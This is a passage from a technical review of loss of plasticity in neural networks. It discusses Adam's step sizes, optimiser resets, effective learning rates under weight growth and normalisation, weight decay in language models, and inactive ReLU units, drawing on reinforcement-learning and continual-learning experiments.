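| 12 | 6.6 | 0.85 | 0.36 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

With an epsilon of 0.1, the step peaks at about 3.6 times the learning rate instead of 6.6. But the ordinary step before the jump shrinks to 0.01/(0.01 + 0.1), or one eleventh, of its former size. Raising the learning rate elevenfold would restore the ordinary step, but the peak would then reach about 40 times the original learning rate. A large epsilon therefore protects against oversized steps only if the designer accepts slower learning from small gradients.

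### A network that memorises changing labels

Lyle and colleagues demonstrated the failure with 5,000 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They gave each image a random label and trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to memorise the labels. After a fixed amount of training, they drew new random labels for the same images and continued training from the current weights. Each set of labels is equally hard to memorise, so a network that keeps its plasticity should do equally well each time.

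The experiment used Adam with a learning rate of 0.001, the library's default betas and an epsilon of 0.000000001. Once a network has memorised its labels, it has almost no error left, so its gradients are tiny and Adam's squared average shrinks towards zero. When the labels change, about nine in ten of its answers become wrong. The gradients grow while the squared average is still small, so Adam takes oversized steps. Training soon diverged, and most of the ReLU units saturated. This can do lasting damage because a unit stuck at zero passes no gradient back to its weights. The network reached only trivial performance on a task that a new network could solve perfectly.

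Lyle and colleagues prevented this by lowering Adam's beta2 from 0.999 to 0.9, to match beta1, and adding 0.001 to the average of squared gradients inside the square root. They made both changes at once, so the experiment doesn't show whether either alone would have been enough. In the hundredfold example, lowering beta2 accounts for nearly all of the reduction in the peak, because adding 0.001 alone would only reduce it from 6.6 to 6.3. The added 0.001 could matter more in the real network, where the gradient of a single weight may be far smaller than 1.

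Dohare and colleagues saw Adam fail on a related problem, in which the images changed instead of the labels. They shuffled the pixels of all 60,000 MNIST training images in a new random order for each of up to 800 tasks. With the default betas, Adam lost plasticity catastrophically, and about 60 percent of the units died early on. Plain gradient descent, which lacks Adam's scaling, also lost plasticity, but more slowly. Adam's constants can therefore make the problem much worse, but they aren't its only cause.

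The type of unit also matters. In *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity*, Lewandowski, Tanaka and colleagues (2023) trained networks that differed only in their activation function on 1,280 MNIST images whose labels were repeatedly shuffled. Networks with ReLU units lost plasticity, while purely linear networks did not. Networks with tanh units, whose output levels off at −1 and 1, kept their plasticity on this small set but lost it on the full dataset. Lyle and colleagues tested only ReLU units in their label experiment, so the same oversized steps might do less damage to networks with other units.

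### What the experiment says about agents' defaults

Mesbahi and colleagues later wrote that the default settings of popular agents "must be significantly adjusted" for long-running, non-stationary tasks, citing only the paper by Lyle and colleagues for this claim. The label experiment, which involved no agent, rewards or target network, supports the narrower claim that Adam's library defaults can fail in supervised learning when every label changes at once.

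Published agents often don't use the library defaults. Lyle and colleagues note that DQN and similar agents frequently use a much larger epsilon, and suggest that researchers have gradually settled on values that keep training stable when targets change. DQN's published settings already resembled both parts of the remedy. Its original optimiser, RMSProp, averages squared gradients over only about 20 steps, and its minimum squared gradient is ten times the amount that Lyle and colleagues added to stabilise Adam.

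In the same paper, Lyle and colleagues also tested a version of DQN on 57 Atari games, with RMSProp and the standard run of 200 million frames. They kept the optimiser's settings and added layer normalisation, which rescales the outputs of each layer. Scores improved across the benchmark. This shows that the standard agent could do better, but not that its published optimiser settings had failed.

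PPO programs commonly include protections against oversized steps. According to Ellis and colleagues, they often set Adam's epsilon to 0.00001, a thousand times the usual library value, although the original PPO paper doesn't mention this. Many also clip the gradient, shrinking the whole vector whenever its length exceeds a limit, which can reduce a spike before Adam computes its averages.

The warning applies more directly to agents that take Adam's constants from a library, such as the default DQN that Mesbahi and colleagues use in dancing catch. Their paper also gives evidence that settings chosen on a short run can fail later. They chose beta2 and epsilon this way, but they changed several other settings at the same time, so a later failure cannot be attributed to Adam alone.

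### Equal betas in PPO

Setting both of Adam's betas to 0.99 slowed PPO's decline on the ant-like robot but did not stop it. For each million steps, Dohare and colleagues also recorded the largest total change in the weights during any single update cycle. Standard Adam kept producing very large changes, while equal betas made the largest changes substantially smaller.

The weights still kept growing. All the versions with stronger remedies, such as a penalty on large weights, also used equal betas, so comparing them with standard PPO overstates the effect of those remedies alone. It is fairer to compare them with PPO that has equal betas and no other remedy. An earlier version of the work, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), avoided this problem by using betas of 0.9 and 0.999 in all three of its PPO variants.

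Ellis and colleagues tested equal betas by training PPO on 55 Atari games for 40 million frames, and on Craftax-Classic, a survival and crafting game, for a billion interactions. Equal betas made no significant difference in Craftax and did not improve results in Atari, where they were tested with only three runs per game. Ellis and colleagues were looking for better scores in runs of standard length, whereas Dohare and colleagues trained past the point at which PPO normally stops. A remedy for late collapse may make little difference in a run that ends before the collapse.

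The remedy also failed in a small driving project. In *Self-Driving Car Racing* (2024), PPO reached an average score of 800 within 400,000 steps but became unstable after about 600,000. The researchers suspected Adam and set both betas to 0.99. The new agent reached a score of 700 in fewer than 100,000 steps, then collapsed very quickly. With equal betas, Adam cannot move a weight by more than the learning rate in one step, so oversized steps from mismatched averages cannot explain the second collapse. The learning rate may have been too high, or the cause may lie outside the optimiser.

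### Resetting Adam at each target refresh

*Resetting the Optimizer in Deep RL* takes the more drastic step of resetting Adam's two averages and its time counter to zero each time the agent refreshes its target network. The paper argues that every refresh creates a new optimisation problem, so gradients from the previous problem contaminate the averages.

Adam's running average of gradients stops being a useful guide when the target is refreshed. The researchers measured the cosine similarity between this average and the newest gradient, which is 1 for identical directions and about 0 for unrelated ones. Over 12 Atari games, it averaged 0.389 just before a refresh and −0.002 just after. But with a beta1 of 0.9, the old gradients make up less than 1 percent of the average after 44 steps, although they take far longer to fade from Adam's average of squared gradients. Refreshes are usually thousands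 of steps apart, so a wrong direction at the start seems unlikely to explain a large effect on its own.

Rainbow scored better with resets on the same 12 games, averaged over ten runs each. The advantage held at every refresh interval except the shortest, and with RMSProp as well as Adam. Resetting at random moments, equally often on average, helped less than resetting at the refresh, so the timing matters. Rainbow's Adam epsilon was already far above the library default, so the larger epsilon had not removed all the benefit of a reset.

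Resetting after every update was the exception, and Rainbow did badly with it. The first step after a reset has no history, so the corrected averages are $g$ and $g^2$, and the weight moves by one learning rate whatever the size of its gradient. If every step is a first step, a weight with a tiny, noisy gradient moves as far as one with a large, consistent gradient.

A better score does not prove that plasticity has improved. Lyle and colleagues tested resets in small image-based environments, measuring plasticity with probe tasks after a million optimiser steps. Resetting only the optimiser did not improve plasticity, but resetting the network's last layer did. Clearing Adam's averages may therefore help an agent learn its current task without repairing any damage to the weights.

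### Restarting only the time counter

Ellis and colleagues keep both averages and restart only the counter $t$ in the correction terms, a method they call Adam-Rel. In effect, this multiplies the step by

$$\frac{\sqrt{1-\beta_2^{n}}}{1-\beta_1^{n}}$$

where $n$ counts the steps since the restart. With the library constants, the factor is 0.32 on the first step, falls to 0.15 by the twelfth and is back to 0.80 after a thousand. In the hundredfold example, it cancels the spike almost exactly, leaving steps of between 1.00 and 1.04 learning rates. If the gradient doesn't jump, the restart simply makes the steps smaller for a while.

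They tested the method on DQN, using ten Atari games and 40 million frames, a fifth of the usual number. They tuned the learning rate separately for each version.

| Version of Adam in DQN | Human-normalised score |
|---|---|
| Standard Adam | 28.8% |
| Averages and counter reset | 23.5% |
| Only the counter restarted | 65.7% |

Restarting the counter also helped PPO, which beat standard Adam in 33 of 55 Atari games, mainly those where the agent was already doing fairly well. In Craftax, the clearest gains were in rare achievements that agents learn late, such as collecting diamonds. Ellis and colleagues take this as a sign of improved plasticity, though they did not measure plasticity with a probe task.

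Full resets made PPO much worse. PPO often makes only about 16 updates on each batch of data before collecting a new one, so a fully reset optimiser never builds up useful averages. *Can Learned Optimization Make Reinforcement Learning Less Difficult?* (2024) similarly argues that a complete reset may throw away what successive batches have in common.

For DQN, the refresh interval may explain part of the disagreement with *Resetting the Optimizer in Deep RL*. Ellis and colleagues refreshed the target network every 1,000 steps, while the other study's default was 8,000. Using that study's published curves, Ellis and colleagues estimated that DQN with full resets had an interquartile mean of 0.49 across the 12 games at the shorter interval and 0.92 at the longer one. Their own agent, which restarted the counter, scored 0.66 at the shorter interval. The two groups used different game settings,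 so these scores don't show which method is better, but they suggest that full resets need a long interval in DQN.

Ellis and colleagues tested whether gradients jump enough to cause the predicted spikes, using PPO in Craftax. After each new batch of data, the gradient's overall size rose by about 29 percent with standard Adam and 45 percent with the restarted counter, then fell below its starting level. In their formula, a lasting 29 percent rise would produce a peak of only about 1.27 learning rates. However, these figures are averages over many batches and could hide a few extreme jumps. Dohare and colleagues recorded the largest changes instead of the average, which may be why they found very large ones in the robot.

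Because these jumps are so modest, the restarted counter probably helps largely by acting as a learning-rate schedule, as Ellis and colleagues suggest. Their tuned settings fit this explanation. The best learning rate for PPO on Atari was 0.002 with the restarted counter, eight times the 0.00025 used with standard Adam. Within a batch of 16 updates, the restart then cuts each step to between 15 and 32 percent of that higher rate. The improvement is useful either way, but it is weak evidence that oversized steps were hurting standard PPO's performance.

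### Failures outside the optimiser

PPO collapsed even with equal betas, so limiting Adam's steps is not always enough. *No Representation, No Trust* (2024) criticises earlier work for treating PPO's decline only as a fall in performance or a problem with Adam. In its experiments on Atari games and simulated robots, the network's internal features also deteriorated, and measures to preserve them reduced the collapse.

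Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026) found that performance stalls in some long PPO runs because the agent estimates its training objective from a limited sample of experience, and those estimates eventually become poor approximations of the true objective. This cause involves neither the optimiser nor a lack of capacity, and even an optimiser that followed the estimates perfectly would make the wrong changes.

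There is also less reason to change Adam's defaults when the environment drifts smoothly, because the gradients are less likely to jump. In *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features*, Chua, Precup and Richards (2026) gradually varied the mass of simulated robots and the slipperiness of a floor, and found that methods that protected existing knowledge did better than methods that reset parts of the network. Their own method links several copies of the learned weights that change at different speeds. They had to update these copies with plain gradient descent, because Adam's rescaling would have erased the differences in speed.

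## How growing weights change the learning rate during a long run

After a sudden change in the targets, Adam's steps can stay too large for a few hundred updates. Weight growth has a slower effect that can build up over the whole run. Weights usually get larger during training, so a step of the same length changes them proportionally less. In a network with normalisation layers, learning can slow almost to a stop even though the set learning rate stays the same. A learning rate that suits the start of a run may therefore be far too low by the middle. In a network without such layers, large weights can instead make training unstable.

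### Layer normalisation and the effective learning rate

Layer normalisation gives a layer's outputs a standard size, separately for each input. If the units compute the weighted sums $h_1, \dots, h_d$, with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, it replaces each sum with

$$\tilde h_i = \frac{h_i - m}{s}$$

Normalisation subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, so sums of 1, 2 and 6 become −0.93, −0.46 and 1.39. If all the layer's weights triple, the sums become 3, 6 and 18, but their mean and standard deviation also triple, so the normalised values stay the same. Most versions then multiply these values by a learned scale and add a learned offset.

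In symbols, $f(c\theta) = f(\theta)$ for any positive number $c$, where $\theta$ stands for the layer's weights. Differentiating both sides with respect to $\theta$ gives $c\,\nabla f(c\theta) = \nabla f(\theta)$, and therefore

$$\nabla f(c\theta) = \frac{1}{c}\,\nabla f(\theta)$$

Only the direction of the weight vector $\theta$ affects the output, so tripling its length makes the gradient a third as large. A step of the same length also turns the longer vector only a third as much. With plain gradient descent, these effects combine, and each step changes the direction a ninth as much. Adam largely cancels the size of the gradient, so its steps stay about the same length and change the direction about a third as much.

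Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning*, express this as an effective learning rate, the rate that would have the same effect if the weights had a norm of 1:

$$\eta_{\text{eff}} = \begin{cases}\eta / \lVert\theta\rVert^2 & \text{for plain gradient descent}\\ \eta / \lVert\theta\rVert & \text{for Adam-like steps}\end{cases}$$

Here $\eta$ is the ordinary learning rate, and the norm $\lVert\theta\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The Adam formula applies only when epsilon is negligible. If the gradients shrink until epsilon dominates the denominator, Adam's steps shrink too, and the effective rate falls almost as fast as in plain gradient descent. A larger epsilon makes this happen sooner.

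Normalisation also encourages the weights to grow. Since the length of $\theta$ has no effect on the output, the gradient is always at right angles to $\theta$. By Pythagoras' theorem, $t$ steps of length $\eta$ then give

$$\lVert\theta_t\rVert^2 = \lVert\theta_0\rVert^2 + \eta^2 t$$

With a starting norm of 1 and steps of length 0.01, the norm reaches 1.34 after 8,000 steps, 3 after 80,000 and 9 after 800,000. A designer who tests learning rates for 8,000 steps would see the effective rate fall by only a quarter, but by step 800,000 it would be a ninth of its original value. In this idealised case, where every step is at right angles to the weights, the squared norm grows linearly, although Lyle and colleagues describe the norm itself as growing linearly. Real Adam updates are only roughly at right angles to the weights, because Adam scales each weight's update separately and averages over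 past gradients.

### Large weights without normalisation

Without normalisation, larger weights in one layer make the output more sensitive to the weights in other layers. For example, suppose a network has two weights and outputs $ab$ for an input of 1. If only $a$ is trained, with half the squared error as the loss, each step of gradient descent multiplies the error by $1 - \eta b^2$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. With $\eta$ at 0.5 and $b$ at 1, each step halves the error. If $b$ grows to 3, the curvature of the loss with respect to $a$, which is $b^2$, rises from 1 to 9. The multiplier is then −3.5, so each step overshoots and leaves an error 3.5 times as large.

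This effect compounds with depth. If every layer of a four-layer ReLU network without bias terms doubles its weights, the output becomes eight times as sensitive to a change in any one layer. Adam limits how far each weight moves, but not how much that movement changes the output. Large weights also take longer to change. At a learning rate of 0.001, typical steps could bring a weight of 0.1 to zero in 100 updates, but a weight of 10 would take 10,000.

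Lyle and colleagues trained networks with and without layer normalisation to memorise random labels for the small photographs in CIFAR-10, changing the labels 500 times. The weights grew in both networks. The gradients of the network's output grew to unstable levels without normalisation and shrank sharply with it. Both networks did worse on later sets of labels.

They then rescaled the normalised network's weights to their original norm after each set of labels, and the network kept learning as well as a new one. Rescaling doesn't change this network's output, so the benefit must come from how it learns afterwards. This is strong evidence that weight growth was slowing the normalised network. The evidence on sharpness in the other network is less direct, because they measured gradients rather than curvature.

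### Weight growth as a hidden learning-rate schedule

Lyle and colleagues turned this rescaling into a method called normalise-and-project. They add layer normalisation before each nonlinearity, such as a ReLU, and regularly rescale each layer's weight matrix $W$ to its initial norm $\rho$:

$$W \leftarrow \rho\,\frac{W}{\lVert W\rVert}$$

Rescaling the weights lets the designer control the effective learning rate directly. The exact interval between rescalings matters little. In Rainbow, rescaling every 1,000 steps gave nearly the same results as rescaling after every step.

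Rainbow often scored worse with a constant effective learning rate than when its weights were allowed to grow, and in some games it failed to improve at all. The growing weights had been lowering the effective rate, and progress in those games depended on that decrease.

To restore the decline, Lyle and colleagues lowered the learning rate linearly from 0.0000625 to 0.000001. They chose this roughly sixtyfold reduction to approximate the average effect of weight growth across games, though it is slightly larger. The reduction closed the gap, and in several games the agent scored much better than with the hidden schedule produced by weight growth. Across 57 Atari games, with four runs each, this version of Rainbow outperformed the standard agent, one with layer normalisation alone and one with a constant effective rate.

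The length of the decline mattered too. Fast schedules led to rapid early progress, but scores often levelled off at a lower value. When the decline lasted for the whole run, the agent learned slowly at first and often improved sharply towards the end. Ending the decline halfway through the run worked best of the four options. Someone who compared these schedules early in the run could easily have picked one that did worse later.

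These results may also explain why weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, often harms agents such as DQN and Rainbow. Lyle and colleagues argue that weight decay keeps the effective learning rate too high for the network to learn some parts of the value function.

When the game changes, a learning rate that suited the end of the last game may be too low for the next one. Lyle and colleagues trained Rainbow on Abbas and colleagues' sequence of ten games, going through it twice. On the second visit to each game, standard Rainbow performed poorly, with or without layer normalisation, while Rainbow with normalise-and-project learned about as well as a new network. They say in their introduction that it outperformed a new agent, but their detailed results don't support this.

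They also reset the optimiser and restarted the learning-rate schedule for every agent whenever the game changed, so the comparison between agents is fair. But the method relied on knowing when the task changed. Two visits to each game also cannot show whether the agent would keep learning indefinitely.

### Raising the effective learning rate again

If a low effective learning rate stops a network from adapting, raising it again should help. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* tests this idea, which it calls re-warming. The method holds the size of the weights steady and temporarily increases the learning rate, either on a fixed schedule or when an automatic test detects a change in the training error.

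Grokking is a delayed jump in a network's ability to handle examples it has not seen. In the paper's first experiment, a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, learned addition modulo 117 from a fifth of the possible pairs of numbers. Such a network usually memorises its training examples within about 1,000 steps, but may take far longer to answer new ones correctly. Raising the learning rate to 0.01 produced the jump even after several hundred thousand steps at a low rate, but raising it to only 0.001 did not.

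A high learning rate was not always enough for the network to handle new examples. After the researchers added layer normalisation, the learned scales in the normalisation layers also had to shrink, because large scales had made the attention layers, which select the relevant parts of the input, difficult to train.

In a second experiment, closer to continual learning, the researchers trained image classifiers on 10, 50 or 100 percent of the CIFAR-10 training images for 70 passes, then on the full set for another 70. Early training on a small part of the data normally reduces a network's final accuracy on new images. With re-warming and a fixed weight norm, the networks reached the same accuracy regardless of how much data they started with. Re-warming helped less when the weights could grow, because larger weights reduced the effect of the higher learning rate.

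Both experiments mainly concern performance on new examples, rather than the ability to reduce training error. They show that a higher effective learning rate can help a network replace features it learned earlier, but they do not show that a higher rate can repair every kind of lost plasticity.

In Atari, at Rainbow's usual update rate, repeatedly raising and lowering the learning rate worked better than resets or a constant rate, but only about as well as a single decline. This suggests that the agent mainly benefited from spending enough time at suitable learning rates. With four times as many updates per unit of experience, the effects on DQN were larger, but training became unstable in games such as Seaquest.

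DQN and Rainbow did much better with these frequent updates when the researchers stopped the cycles after 40 million frames and kept the rate low. The designer of a continual agent would need another way to decide when to lower the rate and raise it again.

### Penalties, clipping and weight normalisation

Several other methods limit the size of the weights or keep them near their starting values. In the table, $L$ is the ordinary training loss, $\theta_0$ are the initial weights and $s$ is the largest size a weight in the layer could have at initialisation.

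| Method | Formula | Added setting |
|---|---|---|
| L2 penalty | $L(\theta) + \lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ | Strength $\lambda$ |
| Penalty towards initial weights | $L(\theta) + \lambda\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2$ | Strength $\lambda$ |
| Weight normalisation | $w = g\,v/\lVert v\rVert$ | None, but $g$ is an extra learned number |
| Weight clipping | $w \leftarrow \min(\max(w, -\kappa s), \kappa s)$ | Width of the range, $\kappa$ |

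An L2 penalty keeps weights small by pulling them all towards zero, but a unit learns very slowly if the weights into and out of it are all close to zero. *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* (Kumar, Marklund and Van Roy, 2023) proposes pulling each weight towards its own initial value instead. A weight that no longer affects the training loss then gradually returns to its initial value, where it can be useful for a later task.

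They compared the penalties on five sequences of image-recognition tasks, using small networks, Adam and ten runs per method. The L2 penalty prevented the loss of plasticity on two of the sequences, while the penalty that pulls weights towards their initial values prevented it on all five. Layer normalisation alone was only partly effective. The weights grew large under some of the successful methods, so weight size cannot be the whole explanation.

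Performance was much worse when Kumar and colleagues replaced the fixed initial weights in the penalty with new random values at every step. Those random values average zero, so over many steps the penalty pulls the weights towards zero, much like an ordinary L2 penalty with added noise.

Weight normalisation (Salimans and Kingma, 2016) splits a unit's weight vector into a length, set by a learned number $g$, and a direction, set by a vector $v$. As Kastner, De La Vega and Farahmand (2026) note in *SingularClip*, this makes the network insensitive to the scale of the underlying weights, just as layer normalisation does. Unless something limits the length of $v$, it can therefore grow and reduce the effective learning rate of $v$.

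In *Weight Clipping for Deep Continual and Reinforcement Learning*, Elsayed, Lan and colleagues (2024) limit each weight to a fixed multiple, $\kappa$, of its usual initial range. For a layer with 100 inputs, that initial range is −0.1 to 0.1, so a $\kappa$ of 2 keeps every weight between −0.2 and 0.2. Clipping doesn't pull weights within these limits towards zero or their starting values, which could help when old knowledge remains useful. In two tasks where the images stayed the same but their labels changed, clipping was the only method tested that kept the network improving.

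In averages over 30 runs, clipping also prevented PPO's late decline on several simulated robots. Elsayed and colleagues left out the robots on which standard PPO did not decline, so these results don't show whether clipping is harmless on those robots. Clipping also greatly improved the performance of DQN and Rainbow on Atari when they made one gradient step per environment step, ten times the default rate in the software used. Those runs lasted only 10 million frames, a twentieth of the usual length.

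The best $\kappa$ varied from 1 in Atari to 10 or more in one image-recognition test, so clipping still needs tuning. Clipping guarantees a limit on how strongly the output can respond to a change in the input, but the limit can be very loose. For a layer with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and a $\kappa$ of 2, the limit is a twentyfold increase in the total change, or 400-fold across two such layers.

The choice among these remedies may matter less once the effective learning rate is controlled. Lyle and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with random labels that changed 200 times, and found large differences between several methods for preserving plasticity. Adding normalise-and-project improved nearly all of the methods and made the differences much smaller.

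Learning can still slow down when the overall size of the weights is fixed. A weight matrix stretches some directions in its input more than others, and its singular values measure how much. If they are 3 and 0.01, a gradient passing back through the layer is 300 times weaker along the second direction than the first. The network will then be slow to learn a new task that depends on the second direction.

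Kastner and colleagues found that the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value grew roughly exponentially in nearly every layer of a network trained on changing labels, even with weight decay. When they gave new networks uneven singular values while holding the overall weight norm constant, the networks with more uneven values took longer to fit a set of images. To correct this, they periodically limit every singular value to between $1/c$ and $c$, which adds two settings, $c$ and the interval between corrections.

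### Weight decay in language models

Language models usually combine normalisation layers with AdamW, a version of Adam that shrinks the weights separately from the gradient step. With learning rate $\eta$ and weight decay $\lambda$, each update subtracts $\eta\lambda\theta$ from the weights. If the gradient steps have length $\eta$ and remain at right angles to the weights, growth and shrinkage eventually balance:

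$$\lVert\theta\rVert^2 \approx \frac{\eta}{2\lambda}, \qquad \eta_{\text{eff}} \approx \sqrt{2\eta\lambda}$$

In this idealised case, quadrupling weight decay doubles the long-run effective learning rate. Weight decay therefore partly sets the effective learning rate, and its full effect may appear only after many steps.

In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026), a common weight decay value of 0.1 did not prevent loss of plasticity. The researchers trained models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, excluding word embeddings, on eight languages in turn. After each cycle, they measured how efficiently a copy of the model learned Vietnamese. All the models eventually got worse at this, although the larger ones took longer. The models had layer normalisation, and the researchers reset the optimiser and warmed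 up the learning rate again for each language. Weight growth was one of several changes that accompanied the decline, and the study didn't identify a single cause.

Stronger weight decay can help a model learn later, even when it makes the initial result worse. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), Han, Bordt and colleagues varied weight decay during pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, then trained the models further on specific tasks (fine-tuning). The table compares the weight decay values that gave the lowest pretraining loss with those that gave the best average score on six reasoning datasets after fine-tuning. Tokens are the pieces of text the models train on.

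| Model | Pretraining tokens per parameter | Best value for pretraining loss | Best value after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion parameters | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

For the OLMo-2 model trained the longest, raising weight decay from 0.1 to 0.3 increased the pretraining loss slightly, from 2.609 to 2.621, but improved the scores after fine-tuning. Han and colleagues say that the best weight decay for pretraining loss differs from the best one for scores after fine-tuning in every model, but in their results, 1.0 is best for both in the largest model. They tested only three values for that model (0, 0.1 and 1.0), so a finer search might have found two different values.

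Part of the benefit of stronger weight decay might come from smaller weights making the same fine-tuning learning rate more effective. But the benefit persisted when Han and colleagues varied that rate, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. They also measure plasticity by the final score, which depends on what a model learned in pretraining as well as on how well it can still learn.

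## How inactive units and lost feature variety stop learning

Some units can stop learning even when the size of the weights is controlled. A ReLU unit that outputs zero on every input receives no gradient, so gradient descent alone cannot reactivate it. Units can also become copies of one another, which leaves a large network with few distinct features. Both changes often accompany loss of plasticity. Methods that keep units active, or replace the least useful ones, have preserved the ability to learn in several long experiments. But these changes do not explain every case of plasticity loss.

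### Why an inactive ReLU unit stops learning

A ReLU unit with inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ computes the weighted sum $z = \sum_j w_j x_j + b$ and outputs $h = \max(0, z)$. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to an incoming weight is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial h}\cdot\frac{dh}{dz}\cdot x_j$$

The middle factor is 1 when $z$ is positive and 0 when it is negative. If $z$ is negative on every training input, the incoming weights and the bias $b$ all get a gradient of zero, however large the error. The gradient of each outgoing weight is proportional to $h$, so it is zero too, and no gradient flows back through the unit to earlier layers.

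For example, a unit with two inputs between 0 and 1, weights of 0.5 and 0.3 and a bias of −0.1 responds to most inputs. If one oversized step moves the bias to −2, the largest possible sum is 0.5 + 0.3 − 2 = −1.2. The unit now outputs zero on every input, so its gradient is also zero and can no longer raise the bias.

A unit in a deeper layer may still recover, because its inputs change as earlier layers learn. An L2 penalty is less likely to help. If the penalty shrinks a unit's weights and bias by the same factor, the unit's summed input moves closer to zero but stays negative. When Dohare and colleagues added an L2 penalty in their experiment with shuffled MNIST pixels, the share of inactive units kept rising.

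Other kinds of unit can get stuck as well. Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025) prove in *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* that gradient descent leaves a unit's incoming weights unchanged whenever the slope of its activation function is zero on all the inputs it receives. A tanh unit with very large weights comes close to this condition, because its output stays near −1 or 1.

### Dead and dormant units

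A ReLU unit is dead if it outputs zero on every input. Since nobody can test every input, Dohare and colleagues checked each unit on 2,000 random images at the start of each task. With plain gradient descent and a learning rate of 0.01, up to 25 percent of the units had died after 800 tasks.

Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a broader definition that includes units with weak outputs. They compare each unit's average output with the average for its layer:

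$$s_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\,|h_i(x)|}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_x\,|h_k(x)|}$$

Here $H$ is the number of units in the layer, and the expectations average over a batch of inputs. A unit is dormant if its score $s_i$ is at or below a threshold $\tau$. In a layer of four units with average outputs of 3.0, 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01, the layer average is 1, so the scores equal the outputs. One unit is dormant at $\tau = 0.025$ and two are at $\tau = 0.1$. At $\tau = 0$, a unit is dormant only if it is dead for every input in the batch.

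Sokar and colleagues say that the scores in a layer sum to 1, but under their formula they average 1. A threshold of 0.1 therefore means a tenth of the layer's average activity, whatever the layer's size.

The score measures a unit's activity rather than its ability to learn. A saturated tanh unit has a high score but almost no gradient. A leaky ReLU unit can have a very low score and still receive a gradient, because it multiplies negative sums by a small number such as 0.01 instead of setting them to zero.

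### Redundant features and rank

Feature rank measures how many independent features a layer provides. Suppose unit A outputs 1, 2 and 3 on three inputs, while unit B outputs 2, 4 and 6. Both units are active, but B is always twice A. If their outgoing weights are $a$ and $b$, they contribute $(a + 2b)$ times A's output. The next layer could get the same result from A alone, so the rank is 1. If B output 3, 1 and 2 instead, the rank would be 2.

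Ordinary rank counts a feature even if it barely differs from the others. Effective rank gives such features less weight. To calculate it, Dohare and colleagues put the outputs in a matrix, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, and find its singular values $\sigma_k$:

$$p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big)$$

Two equal singular values give an effective rank of 2, while values of 9 and 1 give about 1.38. For some experiments, Dohare and colleagues instead count how many of the largest singular values it takes to exceed 99 percent of the sum of all singular values. This count is 2 for values of 9 and 1, so numbers from the two measures are not comparable.

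A simple task may need only a few features, but a low rank becomes a problem if the next task needs different features and training cannot create them. The clearest case is two units that are exact copies. If each multiplies an input of 1 by a weight of 1 and has an outgoing weight of 0.5, the network outputs 1. With a target of 3 and a loss of half the squared error, each incoming weight has a gradient of −1 and each outgoing weight a gradient of −2. A step with a learning rate of 0.1 changes both incoming weights to 1.1 and both outgoing weights to 0.7. The units are still identical, and they will remain so on any later task.

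Joudaki and colleagues prove this for whole networks, including cases where individual weights differ but certain sums of them match. When they widened a trained network by copying its units and continued training with either plain gradient descent or Adam, the network gained no new features. Random noise broke the symmetry between the copies. In simple networks, a single step with noise 1 percent as large as the gradient was enough to start separating them. Vision transformers, a type of image network, also left the symmetric state after a small disturbance but stayed close to it.

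These experiments started with exact copies of units, which ordinary training may never produce. Units that are only similar receive slightly different gradients, so they can separate without added noise. In practice, redundancy may slow learning more often than stop it.

### Measurements inside the agents that switched games

Rainbow's scores fell as it rotated between Atari games. Abbas and colleagues measured how far the network's weights moved during the first half of each of ten visits to Alien. On the tenth visit, the weights moved 20 percent as far as on the first, compared with 75 percent in an agent that played only Alien.

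The rotating agent's gradients shrank, even though its growing training error would normally have produced large ones. The number of nonzero gradients and the sum of their sizes fell much faster than in the agent that played only Alien. A measure based on squared gradients fell less, probably because a few large values dominated it.

Gradients of exactly zero matter especially because Rainbow's optimiser, Adam, can partly compensate for small gradients but cannot keep updating weights whose gradients stay at zero.

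The units' outputs help explain the loss of gradients. In Rainbow, image-processing layers feed two hidden layers of 512 units each, one for estimating the value of a state and one for comparing actions. Less than 1 percent of the outputs in these hidden layers were nonzero, or about five units per layer for a typical image. The image-processing layers stayed active but were also harder to train, because their gradients pass through the hidden layers.

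These figures are averages over many images, and different units may have responded to different images, so the figures do not mean that 99 percent of the units were dead. Still, a unit that responds to one image in a hundred gets a gradient from only that image.

### Keeping half the outputs active with CReLU

If inactive units cause the decline, an activation function that cannot switch off should prevent it. Abbas and colleagues tested the concatenated ReLU, or CReLU, which gives two outputs for each weighted sum:

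$$\text{CReLU}(x) = [\text{ReLU}(x),\ \text{ReLU}(-x)]$$

A sum of 3 gives outputs of 3 and 0, and a sum of −3 gives 0 and 3. Unless the sum is zero, one output is positive, so half of a layer's outputs are active on every input. The gradient can reach the incoming weights through the active output. A unit whose sum is negative on every input behaves like a linear unit, but it can still learn.

With CReLU, Rainbow maintained or improved its scores on successive visits to all five games and matched or exceeded the imaginary reset agent. It also kept its scores up across ten modes of Breakout. In Space Invaders, where standard Rainbow had lost little plasticity, CReLU made no significant difference. In Alien, the number of nonzero gradients no longer fell, and the weights kept changing on all ten visits.

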